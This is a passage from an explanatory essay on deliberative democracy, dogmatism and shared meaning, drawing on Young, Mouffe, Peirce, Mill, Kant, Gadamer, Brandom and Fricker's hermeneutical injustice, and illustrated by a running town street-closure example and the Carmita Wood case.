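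The best evidence also points to a remedy, which is to match the decision rule to the number of women in the group. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, randomly assigned people to groups with different numbers of women and different decision rules. Women took part less than men overall, but the gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously and when groups with many women decided by majority. Unanimity probably helps a small minority because the others need its agreement. Sanders was therefore right that equal rights to speak do not produce equal participation, but wrong if she thought that deliberation could not be repaired.

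The political philosopher Iris Marion Young was concerned with people who speak but are not taken seriously. *Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers, 2007) sets out her distinction between external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, and internal exclusion, which discounts what they say once they are in it. A van driver might tell a town meeting, in halting English, what happened on his round that morning. If the chair thanks him and then asks whether anyone has a relevant point to make, the chair has excluded him internally.

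Young wanted to count greeting, rhetoric and narrative as contributions to public discussion alongside argument. By greeting she meant explicitly acknowledging the people one hopes to persuade. Rhetoric adapts what one says to those people, and narrative can show others a situation they have never been in, sometimes before there is a word for what is wrong with it. From the driver's story, others might learn that the only other place to unload is outside the school. Young's evidence consists of arguments and examples. She argues, for instance, that cool, detached speech is itself a style, and that people who use it can pass off their own interests as neutral while those who speak differently seem irrational.

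Chambers, herself a deliberative democrat, accepts all this, and admits that she at first wondered what greeting had to do with serious politics. Others have accepted rhetoric more cautiously. In 1993 Carol Moseley Braun, then the only black member of the US Senate, spoke with tears and shouts against renewing a patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, two leading deliberative theorists, approved of the speech but called it a "nondeliberative" step that provoked deliberation. Gormley objects that this treats rhetoric as a last resort outside deliberation. He seems right, because the flag's meaning to the descendants of slaves was a reason against honouring it, and her anger helped to show how strong that reason was.

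The political theorist John Dryzek proposed judging rhetoric by its effect on public debate overall. He thought that the Australian politician Pauline Hanson, although "not averse to racial stereotyping", had made the country more deliberative because her speeches brought neglected points of view into the open and provoked replies. Gormley answers that the people she spoke about had no reason to accept the harm to them. Dryzek's standard also requires predicting a speech's effect on a whole country, whereas an audience can ask straight away whether the speech describes people accurately.

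Young's proposal does not make speakers equal, because telling a story well is also a skill, and the owner of the largest shop can pay somebody to write his. Listeners may also respond differently to the same emotion depending on who shows it. The Jury Expert mentions anecdotal evidence that showing emotion makes men more influential and women less so. Accepting more kinds of speech gives the van driver a better chance, but the chair still has to make sure people listen to him.

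### Power outside the discussion

In *Language, Power, and Persuasion* (2000), Kohn doubts that such reforms are enough. She argues that people learn what counts as reasonable speech mainly through academic education and high-status jobs, so a discussion that rewards such speech will favour elites even when everyone is polite. She cites a survey of 15,000 Americans by Sidney Verba and his collaborators, who found that social classes differed least in voting, while sitting on a local board, a more deliberative activity, had one of the closest links to high income and status. In a study of a Vermont town meeting, Jane Mansbridge found that poorer residents were especially unwilling to take part because they feared ridicule for how they spoke.

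Gutmann and Thompson claimed that people meet on more equal terms in deliberation than in a contest of power. Kohn's evidence counts against this as a description of ordinary politics. But Verba's figures are about who sits on boards, and organisers can change that by choosing participants at random, as deliberative polls do. The fear of ridicule is harder to remove, because a person chosen at random may still stay silent.

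Kohn also uses a case that Chambers had offered as a success for deliberation. English speakers in Québec had long taken the dominance of their language for granted. In 1977 the Parti Québécois government passed Bill 101, which protected French partly by banning signs in English. English speakers campaigned against the ban, and in the debate both sides came to accept that French needed active support but that a ban went too far. Kohn agrees that they learned from the discussion, but points out that the English speakers saw nothing to discuss until an election and a law forced them to listen. Polemarchus had said that nobody can persuade people who refuse to listen, and French speakers solved this problem by gaining power.

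Critics call the ideal of fair discussion circular because it needs an equality that discussion cannot create. Benhabib replies that people always begin with imperfect principles and can use discussion to improve them. Kohn finds this convincing as an account of how people reason, but objects that it gives the powerful no motive to start discussing. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before The Revolution*, argues more practically that the duty to rely on persuasion alone applies only under favourable conditions. Elsewhere people may use pressure, but they should try persuasion first and go no further than their opponents' refusal to deliberate justifies. This concedes Kohn's main point but keeps a role for deliberation, because the purpose of the pressure is to bring opponents into discussion. For example, a shopkeeper whose letters the council ignores might organise a traders' strike to get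 a hearing, where she would then have to argue her case.

*Inequality is Always in the Room* (Lupia and Norton, *Daedalus*, 2017) argues that no arrangement can keep power out of a discussion. People judge a speaker by her race, sex, age and clothes before she speaks. The setting also favours some speakers, since an undocumented immigrant enters a public building on different terms from a police officer. Words have histories that speakers do not control. People's attention also runs out, and someone may agree to a proposal because her children are waiting for dinner. An observer cannot distinguish this kind of agreement from one that people deeply share.

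Lupia and Norton support these claims with examples but do not measure how often the effects they describe decide the outcome. In the same issue of *Daedalus*, Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, argues from evidence that careful organisation can keep differences in skill and status from becoming differences in influence. The two positions are compatible, because inequality may be present in every discussion and still do much less damage in some than in others. But a town that wants to call its decision free would have to show that it had organised the discussion carefully.

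Empathy does not reliably make up for what listeners miss. Lupia and Norton recall that Hannah Arendt, writing against forced school desegregation in Little Rock, confidently spoke for a black mother, and that readers now cite the passage as a sign of how little she understood. Scudder (2014) argues that a sense of difference makes people better listeners than appeals to empathy do. Replies that expressed empathy did well in the Reddit results, but this need not contradict Scudder's argument, because a speaker can seem empathetic without understanding the other person.

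Some disadvantaged groups may do better if they first talk among themselves. In *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women in Contexts of Traditional Political Authority*, Deveaux studied land reform in South Africa after apartheid. She warns that adding deliberative procedures to traditional institutions may not give rural women a real say, and suggests that they could also deliberate separately. This would let them work out what they want before they face people with authority over them. Kohn makes a similar point about the labour, civil rights and feminist movements, which all went through a period of separatism.

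### Does every consensus exclude someone?

In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and other works, the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that every consensus, however good the procedure behind it, reflects a temporary balance of power and excludes someone. In her view, presenting a consensus as what reason requires hides this exclusion and makes those who still object look unreasonable. Mouffe wants democracies to keep conflict in the open and turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She objects to the goal of consensus itself, whereas Young and Sanders, as Scudder (2015) notes, object to the means of deliberation, because a discussion that permits only rational argument favours those in power.

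Her claim is plainly true of positions, since the street will be either open or closed to cars and one side will not get what it wants. But losing is different from being shut out of the discussion, and a fair vote need not wrong those who lose it. Mouffe's stronger point is about how the winners describe the result. If the council's minutes say that residents "reached a consensus", the shopkeeper who still objects looks like someone who has missed the point.

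Deliberative democrats have abandoned some of the positions she attacks. Mansbridge, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, argues that deliberation should admit self-interest and even bargaining, because decisions about shared concerns often leave some people better off and others worse off. The shopkeeper may then say, without pretending to speak for the whole town, that the closure will cost her money. Young, in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, likewise rejects the view that citizens must put aside their particular loyalties and look only for what they have in common.

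Mouffe's account also excludes some people. It requires adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality, even if they disagree about what these mean, so it leaves out people who reject both. She accepts this and thinks it better to admit that the boundary is political. A deliberative democrat could say the same about the rule that everyone may speak, which excludes anyone who will take part only if others stay silent.

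A meeting's aim can also exclude people before the meeting begins. Lupia and Norton observe that a Scottish nationalist has little to gain from a meeting to find common ground for the United Kingdom, but could join one on whether the United Kingdom should continue in its present form. They add that the Missouri Compromise of 1820 sought to hold the Union together by admitting one slave state and one free one, and that it had no place for abolitionists, who were right to refuse it. If a council invites residents to agree on how to close the main street, it excludes the view of a shopkeeper who wants the street to stay open. The council could instead ask whether to close the street at all, and publish her objections with the result.

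## Dogma and dialogue

"Dogma" can mean a church's official doctrine, but critics use the word for a belief, true or false, that someone holds or imposes in a way that shuts out challenge. A council that publishes objections alongside its decision gives people a way to reopen the question later. Treating the decision as dogma in the critics' sense removes that option.

Suppose a butcher and a baker are both certain that closing the main street to cars would ruin them. The butcher can say what would change his mind, such as a count showing that most of his customers walk. The baker says any such count would be rigged, no matter who did it. Only the baker is dogmatic, and he would be dogmatic even if he turned out to be right about the closure.

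### Peirce's four ways of settling belief

In his 1877 essay *The Fixation of Belief*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described doubt as an irritation and belief as a calm state that disposes us to act in a certain way. He called the struggle to get from doubt to belief "inquiry" and claimed that its only aim is settled opinion. He argued that people already think their own beliefs are true, so any firm belief will satisfy them, even if they say they want a true one. He then asked which methods can keep an opinion settled.

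The simplest method is tenacity, which means repeating a belief to oneself and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. Peirce granted that tenacity brings peace of mind, and he thought it impertinent to call a man irrational if he had never set out to be rational. The method breaks down because the tenacious man lives among people who think differently, and sooner or later it occurs to him that their opinions may be as good as his.

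The method of authority deals with this problem by fixing belief for a whole community. An institution teaches the approved doctrines, keeps people ignorant of the alternatives and punishes dissenters. Peirce thought this method far superior to tenacity, though he said cruelty always accompanies it. It breaks down because no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and a few people will always think beyond what it teaches. They notice that people in other countries and ages have believed different things, and that they themselves would have believed them too if they had grown up among those people.

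People may then give up force and let one another believe whatever seems "agreeable to reason". According to Peirce, this means whatever we are inclined to believe, which need not agree with experience. Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should be proportional to the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Kepler at one time preferred to match the spheres to the regular solids. Neither man's inclination gives the other a reason to change his mind, and Peirce thought this was why metaphysicians never reach lasting agreement. Inclinations also depend on upbringing. A man may condemn polygamy after consulting only his conscience, then learn that people in another highly cultured country find his own society's treatment of women immoral. He begins to suspect that he would have judged differently if he had been born there.

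The remaining method, which Peirce called the method of science, makes belief depend on something that our thinking cannot affect. It assumes that real things exist whatever we think of them, and that anyone with enough experience who reasoned about them long enough would reach the same conclusion. It is also the only one of the four that a person can apply wrongly by its own standard. The baker's method succeeds as long as he keeps his belief, but the butcher might discover that he had applied his method badly by counting his customers only on market days.

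Peirce argues against the first three methods mainly by predicting that doubt will return, but sometimes it doesn't. The baker may spend his life among people who agree with him, and Peirce himself expected that authority would always govern most of mankind. His better reason, given at the end of the essay, is that a person wants his opinions to fit the facts, and the first three methods give him no reason to expect that they will. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that any firm belief satisfies us. The conflict is less serious if, as he also says, some people really start to doubt a belief once they see that its causes had nothing to do with the facts.

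The method of science also suits some questions better than others. We can count how many customers walk, but it is less clear what investigation could settle whether a florist should bear the cost of making the street safer. For that question, Habermas would ask what everyone concerned could accept.

### Mill on silenced opinions

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that even a unanimous public is not justified in silencing a single dissenter. Silencing him would also wrong everyone else, because they would lose what they could have learned from him. What they would lose depends on whether his opinion is true, partly true or false.

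If people suppress a true opinion, those who reject it lose the chance to correct their mistake. The people who suppress it rarely know it is true. Mill believed the Athenian court that condemned Socrates for impiety and corrupting the young honestly thought him guilty. He accused people who silence others of assuming that they are infallible, by which he meant deciding a question for others without letting them hear the other side. He did not object to people being as sure as they liked of their own opinions.

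Mill raised an objection to his own argument against censorship. Governments levy taxes and fight wars although their judgement is fallible, so they might also be justified in suppressing doctrines they think dangerous. He answered that we are entitled to act on an opinion because people have been free to refute it and have failed. A town can learn from residents' complaints that a tax is bad, but not if it bans complaints. Mill's claim that censors assume their own infallibility is too strong, since a censor can admit that he may be wrong and still think a ban worth the risk. The rest of Mill's answer does not depend on that claim, because a ban still makes the censor's mistakes harder to discover.

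Some people defend a ban on questioning certain beliefs by saying that those beliefs are too useful to put in doubt. Mill replied that people can disagree about what is useful as much as about what is true, and that they can't judge whether a belief is useful if they are forbidden to ask whether it is true.

More often, Mill thought, the silenced opinion is partly true and contains something the general opinion lacks. His example is Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when educated people admired it almost without reservation. Mill thought the admirers were nearer the truth on the whole, but had overlooked the worth of a simple life and the harm done by an artificial one, which Rousseau saw. Similarly, the supporters of a street closure may be right about the children while the shopkeepers are right about deliveries.

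Mill admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, and he did not expect them to combine the true parts of their opposing views. He thought discussion mainly benefits calmer people who are listening, so his argument is weaker where everyone has already taken a side.

It is harder to see what people lose when the silenced opinion is false. Mill argues that a truth nobody contests becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth". One loss is that people no longer know the grounds for it. In geometry a pupil can learn the proofs without hearing anyone dispute them, because all the argument is on one side. But in morals, religion and politics, most of the case for an opinion consists of answers to the case against it, so Mill writes that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He thought a person should hear objections from somebody who believes them,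 not only from a teacher who is about to refute them. Otherwise the person may keep his opinion as a prejudice that no argument can change, or drop it at the first objection that sounds plausible.

People may also lose the meaning of what they believe. Mill observed that Christians sincerely say that the poor are blessed and that people should give away all they have, but follow such teachings only as far as their neighbours do. He was sure that the early Christians, who had to defend their faith against opponents, felt its meaning much more strongly. The contrast may be real, but argument may not have caused it. Many of the first Christians were converts who had chosen the faith despite the hardship it brought, while most of Mill's contemporaries had inherited it.

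Mill thought it was good for a dispute to end because everyone had come to accept the truth, but he also saw a drawback in the loss of opposition. He wanted teachers to make up for it by presenting the difficulties as forcefully as a real opponent would, as Socrates did in Plato's dialogues. The Catholic Church similarly used a "devil's advocate" to argue against declaring someone a saint.

### Kant's public use of reason

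Organisations often need people to carry out decisions they disagree with. In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant tried to reconcile this need with free criticism by distinguishing two uses of reason. A person uses reason publicly when he writes, as a scholar, for everyone who reads. An army officer or a clergyman uses it privately at work, even though we would call his post public. *Kant's Account of Reason*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this use is private because he reasons only about how to do what his employer has told him to do. Kant held that an employer may narrowly restrict the private use of reason, but that the public use must always be free.

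A clergyman must teach his congregation the creed of his church, but he may publish a book about its errors. If he decided that the creed contradicted the core of religion, he would have to resign. Under this arrangement, an organisation can require people to act on a doctrine without making it a dogma. By the same reasoning, a council could expect its traffic officer to enforce a street closure, provided she could publish an article against it.

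Kant held that a church may not put its creed beyond criticism, even by agreement. A contract binding a synod's members to an unalterable creed would be void, even if rulers or treaties confirmed it, because one generation has no right to stop the next from correcting its mistakes. At most, a people could adopt a fixed religious order for a short time, while everyone remained free to point out its faults in print.

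Kant gave the deeper reason in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he wrote that reason has no dictatorial authority and that "its verdict is always simply the agreement of free citizens". Each citizen must be free to express his objections, "or even his veto". Kant does not say that the others must give in to a veto if the man has no reason for it, so the passage need not let one stubborn man decide what counts as reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the passage to mean that a judgement is reasonable only so far as everyone can accept it, and that nobody's rank counts in its favour. This view is closer to Habermas than Kant's categorical imperative is, because it requires hearing from other people.

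The freedom Kant asked for was narrow. He praised Frederick the Great of Prussia for telling his subjects to argue as much as they liked, but to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people in Kant's time, and hardly any women, could publish their views, so most could not address what Kant called "the world of readers".

### Reciting and retelling

Someone who is free to publish may still only repeat what she has heard. The Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin examined this in *Discourse in the Novel*, an essay from the 1930s. He distinguished two ways other people's words enter our thinking, and compared them to the school exercises of reciting a text by heart and retelling it in one's own words.

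Authoritative discourse resembles the recited text. It already has the authority of a religion, a father or a teacher, and people are expected to accept it whether or not it convinces them. They have to accept or reject all of it, and can't adapt it to their own circumstances.

A listener accepts internally persuasive discourse because it makes sense to her, not because an authority backs it. She mixes it with her own words until it belongs partly to her and partly to the person she heard it from. She applies it to new cases, where it may conflict with other ideas that have persuaded her. Bakhtin thought the same words could be both authoritative and internally persuasive, but only rarely.

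The distinction helps explain what Mill meant by the loss of meaning. Suppose two residents hear the council's slogan, "Streets are for people." One repeats it whenever the subject comes up. The other says it probably means that people on foot should come first, then wonders whether it counts against the market stalls that block the pavement. Only the second has begun to use the slogan in her own thinking, and she may end up rejecting it. But people can put a false rumour into their own words as easily as a sound idea, so an internally persuasive belief may still need testing against what others know.

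### Ten rules for a dialogue

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, two argumentation theorists at the University of Amsterdam, worked out rules for that kind of testing. They called their theory pragma-dialectics because it combines the study of what people do with words, or pragmatics, with the study of reasoned debate, or dialectic. Their model is an ideal "critical discussion", in which people try to resolve a disagreement reasonably. They establish that they disagree, settle the rules and what they can take for granted, argue, and then decide whether either side must give way. Ten rules apply, some of which resemble Alexy's:

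1. **Freedom:** nobody may stop another party from putting forward a view or doubting one.
2. **Burden of proof:** anyone who puts forward a view must defend it if asked.
3. **Standpoint:** an attack must concern the view that the other party really put forward.
4. **Relevance:** a defence must bear on the view it is meant to defend.
5. **Unexpressed premise:** nobody may disown an assumption he left unstated, or attribute to others one that they did not make.
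6. **Starting point:** nobody may pretend that the parties have agreed on a premise, or deny that they have.
7. **Argument scheme:** a defence is conclusive only if it uses a suitable kind of argument, such as an analogy, and uses it correctly.
8. **Validity:** the reasoning must be logically valid, or become valid once the speaker adds what he left unstated.
9. **Closure:** a party whose defence fails must withdraw the view, and if a defence is conclusive, the other party must withdraw the doubt.
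10. **Usage:** parties must speak clearly and interpret one another carefully and accurately.

In this theory, a fallacy is any move that breaks one of the rules and so gets in the way of a reasonable resolution. Suppose a shopkeeper at a town meeting asks a supporter of a car ban why he thinks it would help the shops. He answers:

> "A car ban will be good for trade. If you doubt that, prove it won't be. And people who think only about their tills should keep quiet tonight. All right, my survey counted visitors, not sales, and I have no other evidence. But I've made my case, so let's move on."

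His second sentence breaks the burden-of-proof rule. He made the claim and the shopkeeper has only doubted it, so she has nothing to prove. If she had claimed that the ban would ruin trade, she would have had to give evidence too.

He breaks the freedom rule when he tells people who think about their tills to keep quiet. He could fairly have said that traders have a stake in the result and that the meeting should check their figures. That would have given people a reason for caution and left the traders free to speak.

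He breaks the closure rule at the end, when he admits that his only evidence fails but keeps the claim. He should withdraw it. Withdrawing it would not commit him to saying that the ban will hurt trade, because failing to prove something does not prove the opposite. He could still support the ban for the children's sake.

Someone who claims that a ban is good for trade may turn out to be right, but he is being dogmatic if he discourages questions, refuses to give evidence, and keeps his claim when the evidence he does have fails.

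The rules depend on some cooperation from the participants. Someone who never admits that their evidence has failed can claim to have followed the closure rule, and two honest people may disagree about whether a defence was conclusive. The rule ends only the current discussion, so new evidence can reopen the question.

### Trusting people who know more

Nobody can critically discuss everything they believe. A shopkeeper who takes tablets for her blood pressure cannot assess the clinical trials, and if she had to hear and answer every objection first, she would never take them. If every belief held without such discussion is dogma, nearly everything we believe is dogma and the word is useless.

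Kant seems to invite this objection when he mocks people who rely on a book for their understanding and on a doctor to choose their diet. But he blames people for relying on others only when they lack courage rather than understanding. The shopkeeper does not know enough medicine to judge for herself, so following her doctor is no sign of cowardice.

Peirce gave a reason not to reopen every question. He ridiculed philosophers who told people to begin by questioning everything, because putting a question mark after a sentence does not make anyone doubt it. Inquiry needs "a real and living doubt". Unless something such as a rash or a news report makes the shopkeeper suspect her tablets, she has nothing in particular to investigate.

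Mill is less consistent. He says that someone who cannot answer the other side should suspend judgement or admit to following authority, but also that on any question that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge at all. Together these claims would leave most people without a reasoned opinion on most subjects. The first claim is too strict, because people can have good grounds for trusting advice they cannot check, as Gorgias's patients may have had. The shopkeeper knows that her doctor has treated her well for years and that a second doctor, who had nothing to gain, gave the same advice.

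Mill gives a better answer when he considers leaving all difficult objections to trained specialists. He replies that specialists can answer an objection only if someone is free to state it, and that nobody can tell whether their answer is adequate unless the objectors are free to reply. People who trust the specialists need not follow the argument, but they need it to take place. Mill criticised the Catholic Church for letting trusted clergy read heretical books while keeping those books from ordinary believers, who then could not know how well the clergy had answered them.

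Trust in experts therefore differs from dogma partly in whether the experts are free to disagree. Agreement among a hundred doctors is good evidence if any of them could have published a contrary result, but much weaker evidence if a doctor who did so would have lost her job. The other difference is whether the person who trusts the experts would respond to evidence against them. Suppose two patients take the same tablets on the same doctor's advice. One would think again if she learned that the manufacturer was paying him, or that other doctors had found a fault in the trials. The other treats every criticism of him as proof that the critic is malicious, which makes her belief a dogma even if the tablets are good for her.

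Outsiders cannot always tell whether experts are free to disagree. People with bad theories often say that the profession is silencing them, and occasionally someone with a good theory says so truthfully. Outsiders can ask whether the experts have forbidden an objection or have only declined to answer it again. An engineer would silence the inventor of a perpetual motion machine by having his workshop closed, but not by throwing away his tenth letter about it, because the inventor could still try to build the machine and show people that it works.

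An expert's authority is also limited to what she knows. A traffic engineer may know better than anyone in town how many vans a road closure would send past the school. But if she adds that the florist ought to accept the loss for everyone's good, her training gives the florist no special reason to agree.

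## How shared meanings are formed in public

People who argue about what someone ought to accept also have to agree, at least roughly, on what their words mean. Suppose a man collects traders' signatures for closing the main street to cars, and stays in each shop until the owner signs. He then tells the town meeting that the traders have consented. His listeners may agree about everything he did and still disagree about whether the traders consented. Recounting the signatures won't settle this, and a dictionary is unlikely to cover the case. Hans-Georg Gadamer and Robert Brandom both tried to explain how people settle such questions by talking. Gadamer was mainly interested in how a conversation changes the people in it, and Brandom in what it makes them answerable for.

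### Gadamer on starting assumptions

In *Truth and Method* (1960), the German philosopher Gadamer argued that we always understand things through assumptions from our upbringing, our language and our past. He called these assumptions prejudices, in the old sense of judgements made in advance, and thought the Enlightenment had been wrong to treat them all as obstacles. Some mislead us, but we couldn't understand anything without them. We can't list them beforehand and put them aside, because we usually notice an assumption only when something doesn't fit it.

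Suppose a mother tells the meeting that the closure would improve access to the shops, and a shopkeeper replies that it would destroy access. Each thinks the other is talking nonsense. The mother means that her son could walk there alone, while the shopkeeper is thinking of an elderly customer whose daughter drives her to the door. If they keep talking, the mother may begin to ask how the elderly customer would get there, and the shopkeeper may begin to count the boy as someone who has no access now. Each will then mean something slightly different by "access" than she did before, though they may still vote differently. Gadamer called this a fusion of horizons, where a horizon is what someone can see from where she stands.

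He thought it could happen only if each treated the other as someone who might be right about the subject. If the shopkeeper decides that the mother talks that way because she is new to the town, the shopkeeper learns nothing about the street from what she says.

Habermas admired Gadamer's account but thought him too trusting. People may share an understanding because one group has long had the power to decide how everyone talks, and those harmed by this may have no other words for their complaint. Gadamer replied that critics also think in a language they have inherited, so they cannot inspect it from outside. Both points seem right, and they are compatible if people can use some of their inherited words to criticise how others use the rest.

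### Brandom on keeping score

The American philosopher Robert Brandom starts from what people do when they assert something. Speakers commit themselves to whatever follows from the assertion, and to giving reasons for it if asked. This resembles Habermas's idea that speakers vouch for what they say. For Brandom, though, understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it, what it rules out and what would justify it. A parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red would lack the concept, because it would not know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green.

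Listeners keep track of what each speaker is committed to, and of whether he is entitled to it, meaning that he has adequate reasons. Brandom compares this to keeping score in a game. Three remarks at the meeting are enough to show how it works:

1. The man with the petition says, "The traders have consented to the closure."
2. The shopkeeper says, "They signed because you wouldn't leave until they did."
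3. He answers, "Nobody forced them, so they consented."

The caretaker, listening at the back, might keep the following score.

| Remark | What the speaker is now committed to | The man's standing, in the caretaker's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The traders agreed, so the council may count them as supporters | Entitled to his claim until someone gives a reason to doubt it |
| 2 | He pestered them, and people who sign to end pestering have not consented | Still committed to the claim, but no longer entitled to it |
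| 3 | Anyone who agrees without being forced has consented | Committed to a general rule as well, and owes a reason for it |

The man's own score is different, because he thinks the pestering doesn't matter and he has been entitled to his claim all along. There is no official score that could show either of them to be mistaken.

By the third remark the two of them are arguing about what "consent" means, though neither has defined it. The man relied from the start on the step from "nobody forced them" to "they consented", but he has only now said so. Brandom thinks that words such as "if" and "so" exist to let people say that one claim is a reason for another, when before they could only treat it as one. Saying it lets others disagree. The shopkeeper may now ask whether the man's mother consented to the double glazing she bought to get a salesman out of her house. If the man says she did not,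 he has to give up his rule or explain how the traders were different. If the town drops the rule after many such exchanges, "consent" will have come to exclude agreement won by pestering.

Brandom separates whether a speaker was entitled to an assertion from whether it is true, to try to avoid the conclusion that a word means whatever most people leave unchallenged. A resident who relied on a careful traffic count that later proved wrong was entitled to a false claim, and a whole town can be entitled to one in the same way.

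Critics have asked whether Brandom's basic notions, commitment and entitlement, are clear enough to explain meaning. Brandom claims that they are analogous to obligation and permission. Laurier (2021), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that they cannot be, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. Another difficulty is how people can share meanings if the conclusions they draw fix what they mean. The shopkeeper and the man draw different conclusions from "they consented", so they seem to mean different things by it and not to disagree. Brandom answers that they need only be able to work out what the claim commits the other to. The shopkeeper can do that, which is how she knew to ask about the double glazing.

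### Carmita Wood and "sexual harassment"

A person can take part in this game only with the words she has, and sometimes she has no words for what she needs to say. The standard example is Carmita Wood, whose story Clanchy (2023) tells in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*. Wood, a Black single mother, started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. Five years later she became the first woman to hold the post of administrative assistant, which brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers, and stood where she could see him jiggling his hand in his pocket. The stress gave her chronic pain in one arm. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and resigned in 1974.

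In New York, people who resigned could receive unemployment benefits only if they had a good reason for leaving. When an official asked Wood for her reason, she could say only that it was "personal". He denied her claim, and she lost her appeal. She could have described each thing the professor did, though it would have been humiliating, but she had no way to present those things together as a wrong that happened to her as an employee. The words available at the time, such as "flirting", made his conduct seem harmless or a private matter.

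In 1975 Wood went for help to Lin Farley, who taught at Cornell and belonged to a group of women who met to compare experiences. Every woman in the group recognised what Wood described. They decided to hold a public meeting about it and needed a name for the announcement. They considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before somebody suggested "sexual harassment". "Harassment" already meant persistent pestering, so the new term connected small acts that anyone might have excused one at a time. The members of Working Women United, the organisation that grew out of Wood's case, may not have quite settled on their vocabulary. Its press release *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (1975) has "exploitation" in its title and "harassment" in its text.

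They held their meeting in Ithaca on 4 May 1975. The transcript, *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), records testimony from Wood, three waitresses, a mailroom clerk, a factory shop steward and an assistant professor, among others. Women with little else in common could now say that the same thing had happened to them. An account republished by History News Network describes the relief of having a name for "what he did" and not having to explain to friends and family why one had quit.

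The term also gave people new claims to argue over. A lawyer could argue that an employer who imposed a sexual condition on women but not on men was discriminating against them because of their sex, which the Civil Rights Act already prohibited. Smith College's list of early cases includes Adrienne Tomkins, who won only on appeal and settled for $20,000, and Diane Williams, who brought the first successful suit in 1976. People could then dispute whether one incident was enough, or whether a company was responsible for conduct it did not know about. In Brandom's terms, the women had introduced a concept with conditions for applying it and consequences of applying it, and others could challenge either.

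### Hermeneutical injustice

In *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2006) gave the name hermeneutical injustice, meaning injustice to do with interpretation, to what happened to Wood in the benefits office. On the definition she later adopted, a person suffers it when she tries and fails to understand an important social experience or explain it to others, and a significant cause of the failure is that people like her have had too little part in shaping the ideas everyone uses to interpret social life. The second condition separates injustice from bad luck. A man with a disease that no doctor has yet described also struggles to explain himself, but nobody has kept people like him out of medicine. Wood's case meets the condition because women had played little part in deciding what the law counted as a good reason to leave a job.

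Fricker also thought that Wood could not fully understand her own experience. Clanchy reports that several critics find this hard to believe, since Wood took her complaint to a feminist group. They seem right, but the example still works without Fricker's claim, because Wood could not make the official understand.

The missing word may not have been the only obstacle. Working Women United reported a ruling that sexual harassment and its painful effects were not good cause for leaving a job, though the officials may have worded it differently. If the officials understood by then what the professor had done, they refused her because they would not accept it as a reason for leaving.

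Fricker's remedies are to give excluded groups a larger part in forming shared ideas and to train listeners to make allowances for people who are struggling to find words. Clanchy adds a different kind of remedy, a sufficient basic income paid by the state to everyone. With that income, Wood could have fed her children without having to make an official understand her. Clanchy also points out that people sometimes have an interest in not being understood, and that a wider vocabulary can threaten this interest.

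People can know a word and still fail to apply it where it fits. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, considers Brock Turner, a Stanford University swimmer convicted of sexually assaulting an unconscious woman, Chanel Miller. Everyone knew the word "rapist", but many people associate it with strangers and monsters. They also had the idea of a "golden boy", which fitted Turner well and made "rapist" seem not to fit. Falbo argues that this kind of injustice comes from too many distorting concepts, so adding another word will not fix it.

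The meaning of "sexual harassment" is also still disputed. In a 1978 book quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Sexual harassment*, Farley defined it as unwanted male behaviour that "asserts a woman's sex role over her function as a worker". That would cover a manager who always sends the only woman engineer to make the coffee. A definition that the *New York Times* adopted forty years later would not, because it was limited to sexual conduct. Farley told WNYC Studios that companies had embraced the term in their training films and that people no longer understand what it means. Mill had made a similar complaint about Christians who recited teachings they did not follow.

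### Slogans and associations

In the petition example, the man's rule came into the open because the shopkeeper answered him. But people often pick up a way of seeing things from a word, without hearing a claim they could answer. In *The Politics of Language*, Beaver and Stanley (2023) object to theories that treat speech mainly as a way to deliver information. Their own account centres on what they call resonance. A word's resonances are, roughly, whatever tends to go along with its use, including feelings, kinds of people and ways of treating them. Hearing the word often enough attunes listeners to those things, so that certain reactions come to seem natural.

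Beaver and Stanley's examples include a guard at the Belsen concentration camp who told a court that she had dealt with sixteen "pieces" of prisoner. By counting them this way, she took it for granted that prisoners were less than human, without asserting it. In 1996 the American political scientist John DiIulio predicted 270,000 more young predators on the streets over the next two decades, and called some of them "super-predators". Violent crime kept falling, but as Beaver and Stanley point out, a predator is something to kill or cage, so the word made harsh treatment of young offenders look reasonable and rehabilitation hard to imagine.

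They say the term's effect on the law is difficult to quantify but hard to dispute. The effect is certainly hard to separate from other events of the time. By their own account, American imprisonment began to rise in the late 1970s, long before DiIulio's article, and politicians in the 1990s were already competing to look tough. The word may have helped to justify a policy that had other causes.

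Brandom discusses "Boche", an old French insult for Germans. Anyone who uses it infers that a man is cruel from the fact that he is German. Because the word applies to all Germans, someone who rejects the insult can't just deny that a particular German is a Boche. He has to refuse to use the word and say that the inference is bad. The same method works on slogans. "Streets are for people" suggests that drivers are not people. If a van driver asks whether the council thinks he is not a person, someone has to defend the suggestion or drop it. Bakhtin would say that the driver is now answering the slogan instead of reciting it.

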